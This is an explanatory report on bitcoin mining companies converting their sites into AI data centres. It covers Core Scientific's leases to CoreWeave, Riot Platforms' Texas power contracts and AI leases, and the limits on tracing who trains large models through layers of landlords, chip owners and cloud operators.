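# Crypto mining sites turned AI data centres, and the limits of tracking who trains large models

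## What a bitcoin mine can offer an AI developer

Bitcoin miners are companies that run warehouses full of specialised computers to earn bitcoin, a digital currency. Over the past three years or so, many of the large listed miners have begun converting their sites for artificial intelligence (AI). Most lease buildings and electricity to AI firms, while a few buy AI chips and rent out the computing power themselves. Either way, hardware that can train large AI models ends up on land whose owner may have no part in the models, and there are sometimes several other companies between the owner and the developer. This matters for regulation because lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to impose duties based on how much computing was used to train a model, which are easier to enforce if someone other than the developer knows what the chips at a given site are doing.

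### How mining works, and why it pays less than it did

The bitcoin network keeps a public ledger of payments and adds a block of new transactions about every ten minutes. To add a block, a miner must find a number that produces an output below a set target when it is combined with the rest of the block's data and run through the SHA-256 formula. Miners can find this number only by trial and error. Across the whole network, their machines make about 480 sextillion guesses (4.8 × 10²³) for each block, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). The first miner to succeed collects newly issued bitcoin plus the fees that users attach to their transactions.

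Around 2010 people mined bitcoin with graphics processors (GPUs), the family of chip that now trains most AI models. In 2013 manufacturers began shipping chips that only compute SHA-256, and these use so much less electricity per guess that they soon replaced GPUs. Today's mining rigs are built around such chips. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers and passing the results between thousands of processors. A mining rig has neither the circuits nor the network links for this, and no software update can add them. Miners therefore remove the rigs when they convert a site to AI. TheEnergyMag's *The Great Bitcoin Mining Power Shift* (2026) describes listed miners dismantling their fleets and writing down the value of their equipment because of AI conversions.

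Miners all sell the same product at a price they cannot influence, so they compete on cost. Electricity made up about 81% of cash operating costs in the Cambridge survey, which covers firms with nearly half the network's computing power as of mid-2024. Roughly every four years, the bitcoin software halves the number of new coins per block. In April 2024 the number fell from 6.25 to 3.125. Fees made up only about 6% of mining rewards that year, so miners' income in bitcoin fell by nearly half while their electricity bills stayed the same.

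For a while a rising price made up for some of this. Bitcoin rose from $62,763 at the end of June 2024 to $93,390 at the end of the year. It has since fallen back. VanEck's *Mid-July 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) gives a price of $63,742 on 12 July 2026, and Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026) gives $56,109 on 3 December. Listed miners spent an average of about $79,995 in cash to produce one bitcoin in the last quarter of 2025, according to an estimate by the asset manager CoinShares reported in The Block's *Bitcoin miners face breakeven pressure as AI pivot accelerates, CoinShares says*. The gap is wide, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the puzzle gets easier and coins get cheaper to produce when rivals switch off.

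In July 2026 mining brought in about $30.6 a day for each petahash per second (10¹⁵ guesses a second), by VanEck's figures. The average rig in the Cambridge survey used 28.2 joules per trillion guesses. At that efficiency, one petahash per second draws 28.2 kilowatts, or 0.68 megawatt-hours a day, and so earns about $45 per megawatt-hour, which is what the median miner in the same survey paid for electricity alone. A newer rig that uses 15 joules per trillion guesses would earn about $85 per megawatt-hour. Cambridge Judge Business School estimated revenue of $120 to $400 per megawatt-hour from colocation, which means renting out space, power and cooling for machines that the customer owns.

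Miners have moved into AI quickly. In mid-2024 the surveyed firms gave 0.46% of their power capacity to AI and similar computing. By February 2026, analysts' forecasts collected by Ansari (2026) for S&P Global put such work at 71% of 2026 revenue at the miners IREN and Core Scientific and 70% at TeraWulf, though only 13% at Riot Platforms. The share of electricity that has moved from mining to AI is probably smaller, because these are revenue forecasts and AI work earns far more per megawatt than mining does.

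### What carries over, and what has to be built

AI firms mostly want a miner's grid connection. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, modelled several ways of powering AI sites across the continental United States, from grid connections to on-site gas and solar with batteries. They found that the speed of getting power, rather than its unit price, decides which option makes economic sense. The industry analyst Bajarin (2025), in *From Bitcoin to AI*, says that a large substation transformer takes two to three years to deliver, and that in important markets it takes four years or more to get from the first grid study to full power. A miner with a live connection and a working substation can sell an AI developer a way to avoid these delays.

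The land carries over too, often with some of its permits. So do staff who know how to run a very large electrical load, although Bajarin thinks most miners would still have to hire network and storage specialists and engineers who can keep a cluster of AI chips running. The power contract is harder to reuse. Many miners get electricity cheaply by agreeing to switch off when the grid is short, whereas AI customers expect power 99.98% to 99.995% of the time, which allows between about 26 minutes and an hour and three-quarters of downtime a year.

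Most of what is already on a mining site is of little use to an AI developer. A rack of mining rigs gives off around ten kilowatts of heat, which fans can remove. Racks of leading AI chips run at 120 to 180 kilowatts, and above 30 or 40 kilowatts, according to Bajarin, the operator has to bring liquid coolant to the chips. In Bajarin's view, a cooling retrofit alone can approach the cost and complexity of building from scratch. AI halls also need batteries and backup generators, often sized at 1.2 to 2 times the computers' load, while a mine may have no generators. The wiring has to carry a higher voltage, and the floors have to bear more weight. Because mines send very little data, many are in remote places without the fibre-optic lines that an AI cluster depends on.

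Cambridge Judge Business School estimates that a mine costs $0.24 million to $1.2 million per megawatt, depending largely on the price of rigs. The bank J.P. Morgan estimates that a data centre for other firms' AI hardware costs about $9 million per megawatt, and that a business that also buys the chips and sells computing needs about $40 million per megawatt. Other estimates for the data centre without the chips range from $6 million to $15 million per megawatt, and much of the difference seems to come from how much backup equipment each includes.

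Figures from individual companies broadly fit this picture. In 2022 Riot planned to spend $333 million on the first 400 megawatts of a mine in Corsicana, Texas, as Dallas Innovates reported, or about $0.83 million per megawatt. TheEnergyMag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026) gives a budget of $89.8 million for Riot's first AI conversion, 25 megawatts in existing buildings at another Texas site. That is $3.6 million per megawatt, well below the price of a new hall. BitcoinMiningStock's *The Acceleration of AI/HPC Integration* gives a lower figure for Core Scientific's conversions, $1.5 million to $3 million per megawatt. A miner with solid buildings can therefore save a good deal, but most of that saving disappears at the many mines that are rows of shipping containers.

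### Megawatts, chips and operations

Companies describe these sites in megawatts, which can mean either utility capacity or IT power. Utility capacity is the power a site may draw from the grid. IT power, which companies often label "critical IT load", is the power that reaches the computers after cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A hypothetical former mine with 100 megawatts of utility capacity and a ratio of 1.25 would have 80 megawatts of IT power.

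Published capacity figures use different measures. TeraWulf (2026) lists its halls in megawatts of critical IT load, while *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) uses megawatts for the load of the whole facility. A headline total can also combine contracted capacity, which exists in a signed lease, with energised capacity, which has live power, and operating capacity, which has AI chips running in it. In early 2026 TeraWulf listed a 16-megawatt hall as operational alongside two 168-megawatt halls that would not have power until the second half of the year.

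The chips can be used for training or inference. Training builds a model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. An operator can switch the same chips between the two, so an inventory of the hardware doesn't show which one it is used for.

The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster. The computation that goes into a training run is roughly

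number of chips × peak speed of each in FLOP/s × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running time.

Chips vary widely in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and a chip twice as fast counts as two H100e.

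Suppose Saltbush's hall holds H100s and each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. Eighty megawatts would then power about 57,000 of them. If they all train one model for 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic, at 40% of peak speed (which is half the 8-bit peak), they perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer chips would perform more computation with the same electricity. Once the type of chip is known, a site's power capacity therefore gives a rough ceiling on what it could train, but it doesn't show whether anyone has trained a model there.

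### Six firms in one building

Saltbush owns the land, the hall and the grid connection. It leases the hall to Tern on a triple-net lease, under which the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Tern is young and has little money, so Saltbush's lenders worry whether it can pay fifteen years of rent. To reassure them, a much richer company, Granite, promises to pay if Tern does not, which is called a backstop. The chips belong to Chalk, a finance company that bought them with borrowed money. Tern hires Cloudberry to run the chips and sell time on them. Cloudberry is a neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Its customer Endive is the end user and is training a language model.

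The contracts would settle exactly what each company gets to know, but their roles alone suggest something like this:

| Layer | Can normally observe | Has no routine view of |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner (Saltbush) | Power drawn, heat removed, equipment coming through the gate | Cloudberry's customers and their work |
| Tenant (Tern) | The hall's design, the hardware installed, its contract with the cloud operator | The work on the chips |
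| Guarantor (Granite) | The tenant's finances and the terms of the lease | Almost anything technical |
| Chip owner (Chalk) | Number, type and location of the chips | Who is using them on a given day |
| Cloud operator (Cloudberry) | The account holder, chips reserved, hours used | Often, what the customer's software is doing |
| End user (Endive) | The model, the data and the purpose | Perhaps who owns the building |

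The cloud operator's row is the least certain. Bajarin lists the software that an AI cloud needs, including schedulers that balance training against inference and systems that log and monitor jobs. An operator who runs all of that for its customers can tell a good deal about their work. But a large customer may rent whole machines and install its own scheduler, and then the operator may know little beyond the name on the account and how busy the chips are. A big training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy in step for weeks, while inference rises and falls with user demand, so the site owner may be able to guess the kind of work from the electricity meter, but not whose model it is.

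Real arrangements usually involve fewer than six parties because one firm fills several roles. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners’ real prize is power as AI reshapes mining* describes two examples. Cipher Mining leases 300 megawatts of space and power to Amazon's cloud division for 15 years, for a total of about $5.5 billion, and leaves the computing to Amazon. IREN owns the site and the chips, operates the cloud service, and sells computing to Microsoft under a five-year contract worth about $9.7 billion, using 200 megawatts of IT power. This works out to roughly $1.2 million per megawatt per year for Cipher and $9.7 million for IREN, and most of the difference presumably pays for the chips.

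IREN's position lets it see the hardware and the account, which Cipher has no reason to see. But the account belongs to Microsoft, which could use the chips for its own models or sell the time to somebody else. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle are hyperscalers, the largest owners of computing capacity. All but Meta run cloud businesses, so a contract that names a hyperscaler may not identify the end user.

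For any converted mine, then, the things to find out are where the chips are, who owns them, who uses them, and for what.

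## Core Scientific and CoreWeave: a mining host becomes a data centre landlord

Core Scientific was already a landlord of sorts before it moved into AI. From 2017 it built bitcoin mines for its own rigs, and it also hosted other miners' rigs on contracts of one to three years, under which they paid for space, electricity and repairs. Today most of its revenue comes from CoreWeave, a neocloud that installs AI chips in Core Scientific's buildings and rents the chips to AI developers. This was the earliest large conversion of a miner's sites, and it is fairly well documented because both companies are publicly traded.

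### From bankruptcy to 590 megawatts

Electricity cost Core Scientific more than it expected in 2022, and the company went bankrupt. An exhibit list from Core Scientific dates the court's confirmation order to 16 January 2024, and the company emerged from bankruptcy a week later. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report to the US securities regulator, dates its first AI contract to February 2024, under which CoreWeave took 16 megawatts at a site in Austin, Texas.

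In June 2024 the two companies signed a much bigger contract, for 200 megawatts of IT power. CoreWeave then exercised a series of options, and by early 2025 it had leased about 590 megawatts. At the end of 2025 Core Scientific had ten sites in seven states, with 1,426 megawatts of utility capacity, and estimated that they could supply 920 megawatts to customers' computers. CoreWeave had therefore leased nearly two-thirds of the capacity Core Scientific could offer customers.

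Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q4 2025 earnings summary* describes a 12-year contract worth about $850 million a year, or roughly $1.4 million per megawatt. The annual report says only that the company's colocation contracts run for ten years or more. Either term is far longer than any Core Scientific had with the miners it used to host.

On 7 July 2025 CoreWeave signed a merger agreement to buy Core Scientific, its landlord, for about $9 billion in CoreWeave shares. Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down on 30 October, and the company ended the agreement the same day. It owed no termination fee, though it had spent $21.6 million on advisers. The leases continued, and at the end of the year CoreWeave still accounted for all of Core Scientific's colocation revenue.

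### Demolition, then construction

Core Scientific expects that it will usually commit to demolishing a mining hall when a colocation customer signs a lease, and it then writes down the value of the property it will demolish. In 2024 it wrote down $122.9 million of property and equipment, largely for this reason, and in 2025 another $11.4 million. It also spent $4.4 million on demolition in 2025. The company at first accounted for the demolished property incorrectly and had to correct its accounts for 2024 and the first three quarters of 2025. It kept the land and the grid connections but seems to have replaced much of what stood on the land, so "conversion" slightly overstates how much it reused.

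Core Scientific keeps some rigs mining during the building work to meet its existing power commitments. Utilities increasingly ask large customers to commit to a minimum monthly demand, so an empty hall can cost money. Still, the fleet, including rigs it hosted for others, shrank from about 171,100 to 151,400 over 2025. The company mined 2,276 bitcoin that year, down from 6,595 the year before, partly because the April 2024 halving had cut the reward. By the second quarter of 2026, its own mining was losing money even before head-office costs, with $21.5 million of revenue against $33.7 million of direct costs.

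Once the old hall is down, contractors build one that can power and cool AI racks. Getting the equipment is often the slow part. Core Scientific reports waits of 12 to 18 months or more for transformers, switchgear, generators and advanced cooling systems. It estimates that a conventional large data centre takes 18 to 24 months from choosing the site to switching on the power, excluding the wait for a grid connection. The tenant can install its servers once the hall has power, and Core Scientific starts billing when the service begins.

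CoreWeave paid for most of the work on its own halls. The annual report describes the project as funded "almost entirely by the customer", with a fixed cap on Core Scientific's contribution. In 2025 Core Scientific received $554.9 million of this funding from its colocation customer, about three-quarters of the $729 million it spent on property and equipment. Core Scientific records the money as prepaid licence fees, so in effect CoreWeave lent Core Scientific this money and recovers it through lower rent payments.

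The cost per converted megawatt is harder to determine. Core Scientific spent about $1.78 billion on property and equipment between the start of 2024 and June 2026. That is $4.5 million for each of the 395 megawatts it was billing for by then, or $3 million for each of the full 590 megawatts, some of which were unfinished. Both figures include spending on other sites and on mining equipment, and may omit things that CoreWeave bought directly. They are at or above the top of the range BitcoinMiningStock gave for these conversions, $1.5 million to $3 million per megawatt, but well below J.P. Morgan's figure of $9 million per megawatt for a new data centre.

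CoreWeave signed the Austin lease in February 2024 and it began operating in the second quarter, which suggests that the site needed little rebuilding. Denton, north of Dallas, took longer. *Core Scientific Energizes 350 MW Capacity, Sees 200 MW Billing*, a summary of the company's March 2026 call with investors, describes a 262-megawatt campus there. By the last quarter of 2025, Core Scientific had delivered 67 megawatts in three buildings. By the time of the call, the 90-megawatt northern part was fully operational and the first 41-megawatt hall in the southern part had power. Half the campus therefore had power about 20 months after the June 2024 contract, though CoreWeave may have ordered some of it later. A third site, in Marble, North Carolina, also began adding to revenue in 2025.

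The work as a whole ran late. According to Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q3 2025 earnings summary*, the company planned in the autumn of 2025 to have 250 megawatts of billable capacity by the end of the year. It had 120, and was still at 225 at the end of March, so it missed the target by at least three months. Core Scientific's general list of possible causes of delay includes slow contractors, scarce equipment, bad weather and design changes by tenants.

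### Contracted, powered and billed

The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the annual report. The March billing figure and the figures for June and July 2026 come from Core Scientific's second-quarter results (2026). The estimate of about 350 megawatts with live power comes from its fourth-quarter results, published in early March 2026. The last row comes from NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026).

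| Date | Leased to CoreWeave (MW) | With live power (MW) | Billing (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 16 | – | – |
| June 2024 | 216 | – | – |
| Early 2025 | about 590 | – | – |
| End of December 2025 | 590 | – | 120 |
| Early March 2026 | 590 | about 350 | nearly 200 |
| End of March 2026 | 590 | – | 225 |
| End of June 2026 | 590 | – | 395 |
| Mid-July 2026 | 590 | – | 437 |
| Third-quarter 2026 results | 590 | – | 485 |

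In early March 2026, a report could accurately have given CoreWeave's capacity at these sites as 590, 350 or 200 megawatts, depending on the column used. None of the columns measures operating capacity. Data centre leases of this kind commonly require the tenant to pay for its capacity whether or not it uses it, so a billed megawatt might be powering a training run or might not be in use at all.

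Core Scientific's electricity bill gives a rough indication of how busy its halls are. The company passes on the cost of power to its colocation customers without a markup, and in the second quarter of 2026 that cost was $35.1 million. At $45 per megawatt-hour, which the median miner in the Cambridge survey paid, this would buy about 780,000 megawatt-hours, or an average draw of 357 megawatts over the quarter. Billed capacity rose from 225 to 395 megawatts in the same three months, so it averaged perhaps 310. After allowing for cooling, these figures are consistent with halls full of busy machines. But the price is a guess, and at $70 per megawatt-hour the average draw would be only about 230 megawatts, which would suggest much emptier halls. Core Scientific has the meter readings that show the actual draw.

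Core Scientific could still meet its early 2027 target for the full 590 megawatts. It has meanwhile signed a second large tenant, AMD, which competes with Nvidia in designing AI chips. AMD's 15-year agreements cover about 530 megawatts across five sites and are worth more than $14 billion. They took Core Scientific's total leased capacity to about 1.1 gigawatts. AMD's rent works out at nearly $1.8 million per megawatt a year, noticeably more than CoreWeave's. One possible reason is that Core Scientific is now borrowing heavily to build, whereas CoreWeave had advanced the money itself. Core Scientific raised $4.28 billion of debt in the first half of 2026. On its March call, the company had said it had room to borrow up to $4 billion against the CoreWeave leases.

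Colocation brought in 5% of Core Scientific's revenue in 2024, 20% in 2025 and 83% in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it brought in $215.4 million.

### Who supplies what

Core Scientific supplies the hall, electricity, cooling, security guards and the staff who keep the building running. CoreWeave brings, connects and runs the servers. Core Scientific says customers choose this arrangement, called colocation, partly because it lets them keep control of "their hardware, software and data".

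CoreWeave pays variable charges on top of a fixed monthly licence fee, which depends on how many megawatts it has reserved and covers physical security and routine upkeep. In the second quarter of 2026, licence fees came to $98.8 million, electricity to $35.1 million, and maintenance and other items to $2.8 million. Because Core Scientific runs the building and charges separately for power, the arrangement looks closer to what the industry calls a modified gross lease than to a triple-net lease.

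The fees CoreWeave pays Core Scientific do not depend on what CoreWeave computes or for whom. Core Scientific would presumably charge the same whether CoreWeave gave a whole hall to one developer's training run or split it among a hundred small customers.

### What the landlord can find out

Core Scientific knows less about what the computers in its buildings are doing than it did when it hosted mining rigs. It installed, monitored, repaired and tuned those rigs for their owners, and it knew they were mining bitcoin. An AI tenant manages its own machines and can use them for almost anything.

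Core Scientific can still observe a lot about CoreWeave's hardware and power use. It has to measure CoreWeave's electricity to bill for it. It designs the power and cooling around the racks CoreWeave plans to install, so it can narrow down the type of chip. It controls entry to the site, so it can count what comes in. Its staff may also handle the machines, because tenants can pay separately for maintenance on their own equipment.

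An owner could use this to work out a ceiling on the computing at a site. If H100s drawing 1.4 kilowatts each used all 262 megawatts at Denton, there would be about 187,000 of them. On the assumptions used earlier for Saltbush's hall, a 90-day training run on the whole campus would perform about 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well within the range that the new laws on large models are meant to cover. So Core Scientific could tell a regulator, with some confidence, that somebody *could* be training a very large model at Denton.

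It would be harder for Core Scientific to tell whether anybody is training a large model. Meter readings give some indication of the kind of work only if one customer has a hall to itself. If several share it, the meter records their combined power use. CoreWeave could also move a job from Denton to Marble and have no reason to tell Core Scientific. The customers' names are in CoreWeave's records, which Core Scientific can't routinely access under plain colocation.

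### From the building to the user

Public filings show that Core Scientific's 2025 colocation revenue came from Austin, Denton and Marble, and that all of it came from CoreWeave, so CoreWeave must have been the tenant at all three sites. An outsider can work this out from the filings alone.

The link between CoreWeave and its own customers is weaker. Core Scientific's annual report calls CoreWeave "our end customer", which is true only of the lease, because CoreWeave rents the chips to others. Some of those customers become public through CoreWeave's financing. Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that CoreWeave was seeking a $4.3 billion loan tied to its contract with Meta. If the report is right, Meta is a very large customer, but a contract with CoreWeave doesn't show that Meta's work runs at Denton or any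 other Core Scientific site.

CoreWeave's customer list doesn't show who uses Core Scientific's sites, because CoreWeave has too much capacity elsewhere. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $3.66 billion, with about $132.5 billion of contracted work still to come. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of CoreWeave's whole chip fleet, but revenue also gives a rough idea of its scale. If CoreWeave earned what IREN expects from Microsoft, $9.7 million a year per megawatt of IT power, its annualised revenue would imply about 1,500 megawatts. Core Scientific's 485 megawatts would be roughly a third of that. Meta could be using Core Scientific's sites, CoreWeave's other capacity, or both.

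AMD's arrangement will also make the first link less clear. Almost all of the 485 megawatts billed in the autumn of 2026 is probably still CoreWeave's, because AMD's leases are only months old. Once both tenants are paying rent, a company-wide total will no longer show how much each occupies. AMD's leases also don't show who will use the chips, which could be its own engineers or customers who rent computing built on its hardware.

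### Does the extra layer matter?

There is a good case that it doesn't. CoreWeave is a large listed company with a known address and quarterly accounts. A government that wanted to know who was using the chips at Denton could skip the landlord and ask CoreWeave, which has the contracts and knows which customers have reserved which machines. Making Core Scientific find out as well would mean giving a building operator access to confidential information about its tenant's customers, in order to produce a second copy of an answer that already exists. Nor is there anything peculiar to bitcoin miners here. Core Scientific's competitors include Equinix and Digital Realty, which are established data centre companies, and their colocation customers also bring their own machines. (Whether US law would treat a colocation landlord as a cloud provider is a separate question.)

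The opposing case starts with the fact that a building is easier to find than a customer. Tracing who uses a 262-megawatt campus in Texas means going from the owner to CoreWeave, then to CoreWeave's customer, and perhaps to another party after that. Each step depends on a different private contract, and a company at one step may be unable to check what the next one tells it. The specific rules that Core Scientific lists for its data centres are mostly about electricity, permits and taxes. A 2025 Texas law, for instance, requires large new sites to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut off their power remotely in an emergency, which the operator can do without knowing whose model is running there.

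It is also partly luck that the tenant's name is public. Core Scientific warns investors about its dependence on CoreWeave because losing its only customer would badly hurt shareholders, not for reasons of AI oversight. A landlord with twenty smaller tenants would have less reason to name any of them. CoreWeave may also not stay prominent for the full twelve years. It lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026, after $846 million of net interest costs. If it got into serious trouble, its chips might pass to its lenders or a buyer, and its customers' contracts might go elsewhere.

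The first case seems stronger for these two companies. If Core Scientific's shareholders had approved the merger, CoreWeave would now own the land and the halls as well as operate the chips, and a regulator would have one fewer company to contact. The public would know no more about who trains models at Denton, because CoreWeave already holds that information and its landlord never did. The banks also have some of it, since they presumably read a customer's contract before lending billions against it.

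Core Scientific would be more useful as a check on what CoreWeave reports. If CoreWeave told a regulator that a campus was half empty, or that it held only a few thousand older chips doing light work, the landlord's meter readings and delivery records could show whether that was plausible. Core Scientific wouldn't need to know who CoreWeave's customers are to do this.

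## Riot Platforms in Texas: power contracts and a blocked energy survey

Core Scientific's meter readings would help a regulator only if someone had the right to request them. In early 2024 the US government tried to make bitcoin miners report their electricity use, and Riot Platforms helped block the effort. Riot is a Colorado company whose two largest sites are in Texas, in Rockdale (north-east of Austin) and Corsicana (south of Dallas). For years it made money from the Texas electricity market by switching its machines off at the right times. It has since leased more than a gigawatt of capacity to AI companies, which want the same grid connections but have little interest in switching their machines off.

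### How a mine earns money by stopping

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a separate electricity grid that covers most of the state and has few links to the rest of the country. Wholesale prices there change every few minutes. They are often below $30 per megawatt-hour but can reach a cap of $5,000 when supply runs short.

At Rockdale, Riot has a long-term contract for 345 megawatts at fixed prices, running to 2030, and it can sell the power it doesn't use at the market price. Suppose the fixed price is $30 per megawatt-hour and mining earns $60 per megawatt-hour. Riot then makes $30 on each megawatt-hour it uses for mining. If the market price jumps to $1,000, it can switch off the rigs and make $970 by selling the power instead. Selling is more profitable whenever the market price is above $60, regardless of the contract price. Riot can do this as often as it likes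 because a rig that stops for an hour loses only that hour's bitcoin.

ERCOT also pays large users to be ready to cut their demand at short notice, even if it never asks them to. Large users bear much of the cost of Texas's transmission lines, based on how much power they draw in four 15-minute periods a year, one at the peak of grid-wide demand in each month from June to September. A miner that predicts those periods correctly and switches off avoids most of this charge.

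During the winter storm of February 2021, power plants froze and much of Texas lost electricity. Riot Platforms later told investors that, at ERCOT's request, Rockdale's operator, Whinstone, stopped supplying its customers and sold the power back to the grid. Riot bought Whinstone a few months after the storm. Riot reported $31.7 million in power and demand-response credits for August 2023, when Texas had a heatwave. It mined 333 bitcoin that month, worth about $9 million.

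Riot reports this income as "power curtailment credits", separately from its revenue. The figures for the credits from 2023 to 2025 come from Riot. The figures for the credits in 2021 and 2022, and the revenue figures, come from edgar.tools, a site that tabulates company filings.

| Year | Curtailment credits ($ million) | Revenue ($ million) | Credits as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 213 | 3% |
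| 2022 | 27 | 259 | 10% |
| 2023 | 71.2 | 281 | 25% |
| 2024 | 33.7 | 377 | 9% |
| 2025 | 56.7 | 647 | 9% |

That is about $196 million over five years. The amount varies a good deal with the weather, and summer matters most. BitcoinMiningStock's *Riot Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* puts the credits at $31 million for July to September 2025 alone, which cut Riot's net power cost to $32 per megawatt-hour, compared with $45 for the median miner in the Cambridge survey. In the same quarter of 2026 the credits came to $24.7 million, according to 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Riot's results. Riot's net profit that quarter was only $4 million, so it would have lost money without the credits.

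The right to resell power is also valuable in itself, and its value rises when traders expect higher prices, so Riot treats the Rockdale contract as a financial asset. Changes in the value of such assets added about $135 million to its results between 2021 and 2024, though this gain was unrealized.

Critics object that Texans pay Riot not to use electricity that it bought cheaply. Riot and its supporters answer that the mine cuts demand by hundreds of megawatts in exactly the hours when the grid is short of power. Both descriptions are accurate. But if the mine wouldn't be there without the payments, Texas is partly paying to remove demand that the payments helped to attract.

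### Why an AI tenant keeps running

IREN's AI contract with Microsoft works out at about $1,100 per megawatt-hour, and the market price of power in Texas goes above that for only a few hours in most years. A miner earning $60 per megawatt-hour has a reason to shut down far more often.

AI work is also harder to interrupt than mining. If a training run suddenly loses power, it loses all progress since the model was last saved, and restarting takes time. Interrupting an inference service leaves users waiting for answers. At Corsicana, the tenant will also owe rent on every megawatt, whether or not it uses the power.

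AI sites can still be somewhat flexible about when they draw power from the grid. In 2025, Google agreed with utilities in Indiana and Tennessee to shift some machine-learning work away from hours of high demand. A site with enough batteries or generators can also leave the grid for a while without stopping its computers. But these arrangements cover only a few hours of grid strain a year, and they need equipment that a crypto mine never had to buy.

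When Riot converts a site, it loses most of that site's curtailment income. Any remaining credits would probably go to the tenant, which pays for the electricity. Riot can easily afford this, because the Corsicana lease will bring in nearly $2 million per megawatt a year. Riot's 2025 credits would have been worth about $81,000 per megawatt if they had all come from Rockdale's 700 megawatts.

ERCOT has more to lose. It has been able to count on the mines to stop drawing power during a shortage, because high prices gave their owners a reason to shut down. After conversion, the same connections will supply machines whose owners will pay almost any price to keep them running.

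### The queue for power, and what applicants disclose

Riot's chief executive, Jason Les, told investors that "the AI era has two binding constraints, power and execution," according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Riot Platforms Inc Earnings Call*. The power constraint is visible in ERCOT's queue. By November 2025, companies had asked to connect more than 220 gigawatts of new large loads, most of it for data centres, while the highest demand the grid had ever met was about 85.5 gigawatts.

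Developers will never build most of these projects. A developer that wants one site may apply for five, in different parts of the state, and keep whichever gets power first. The extra applications slow the queue for everyone. Before a utility connects a large user, engineers have to study whether nearby lines and transformers can carry the extra load, and the answer depends on which other projects they assume will go ahead. If a neighbouring project drops out, they may have to redo the study. ERCOT has been moving towards studying applications in batches, partly to avoid these repeat studies.

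The Texas legislature responded in June 2025 with Senate Bill 6. The law covers new loads of 75 megawatts or more, and the state's Public Utility Commission can lower that threshold. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, prove that it controls the land and put up money to show that it is serious. It must also tell its utility about any backup generators that could carry at least half of the site's demand, and whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. The utility can pass this information to ERCOT and the commission, but the public doesn't normally see it.

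Senate Bill 6 also has rules for emergencies. The remote cut-off rule on Core Scientific's list comes from this law and covers users that connect after the end of 2025. ERCOT can also require large users to run their backup generators or reduce demand before it cuts anyone off. The law also requires ERCOT to set up a service that pays large users for voluntary reductions, which could give AI sites a smaller version of the income miners used to earn.

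The commission has been turning the law into detailed rules through several proceedings, which cover connection standards, forecasts of future demand, voluntary reductions in power use, and data centres that share a site with a power plant. The law also requires the commission to reconsider how Texas divides up transmission costs. If it moves away from basing them on power use during the four summer peaks, the remaining miners will lose one of their best savings.

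These rules are meant to establish whether a project is real and how it will affect the grid, which hardly depends on who will use the computers. ERCOT sorts projects into broad types, such as data centres and crypto mines, and the applicant is often a site owner that doesn't yet have a tenant. At Corsicana, for example, Riot was already planning its mine in 2022 but announced the tenant for the whole campus more than four years later.

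A 2023 Texas law requires crypto mines with more than 75 megawatts of interruptible demand to register with the Public Utility Commission. They must report the site's location, its owner, its peak demand in the past year and its expected peak demand over the next five years. But the duty applies to "virtual currency mining", so a mine that becomes an AI data centre presumably drops off the register, even though its new use would be of more interest to an AI regulator.

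### Three leases and more than a gigawatt

Riot came to AI later than Core Scientific. CryptoSlate's *70% of top Bitcoin miners are already using AI income to survive* reports that during 2025 Riot paused part of its mining expansion to study whether about 600 megawatts at its Corsicana site would suit AI, and cut its year-end hash rate target by nearly a fifth. In October 2025 Riot announced a design that would use the entire site for data centres. The activist investor Starboard Value later pressed it to move faster.

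Riot's first tenant was AMD, which also leases from Core Scientific. AMD took 25 megawatts at Rockdale from January 2026 in a ten-year deal worth $311 million, with options to expand to 200 megawatts, according to Blockspace's *Riot 2025 earnings*. AMD soon doubled its capacity to 50 megawatts. MarketBeat's *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* gives delivery dates of November 2026 and May 2027 for the additional space, and a cost of $83.2 million, or about $3.3 million per megawatt.

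In the summer of 2026, a second tenant leased 191 megawatts at Rockdale for 20 years. Riot's lawyers describe the tenant only as "a leading frontier AI lab", meaning a company that develops some of the most capable models. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease at Rockdale* puts the lease's initial value at $9.1 billion and its end date at June 2048.

On 4 November 2026, Riot announced that it had leased the whole Corsicana campus for 15 years. The lease covers 910 megawatts of IT power on 332 acres and is worth about $28 billion, or up to $54 billion if the tenant uses both five-year extensions. 品傳媒 reports that the tenant is the same unnamed lab.

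| Site and tenant | IT power (MW) | Initial term | Initial value | Value per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockdale, AMD (first 25 MW only) | 25 | 10 years | $311 million | $1.2 million |
| Rockdale, unnamed AI lab | 191 | 20 years | $9.1 billion | $2.4 million |
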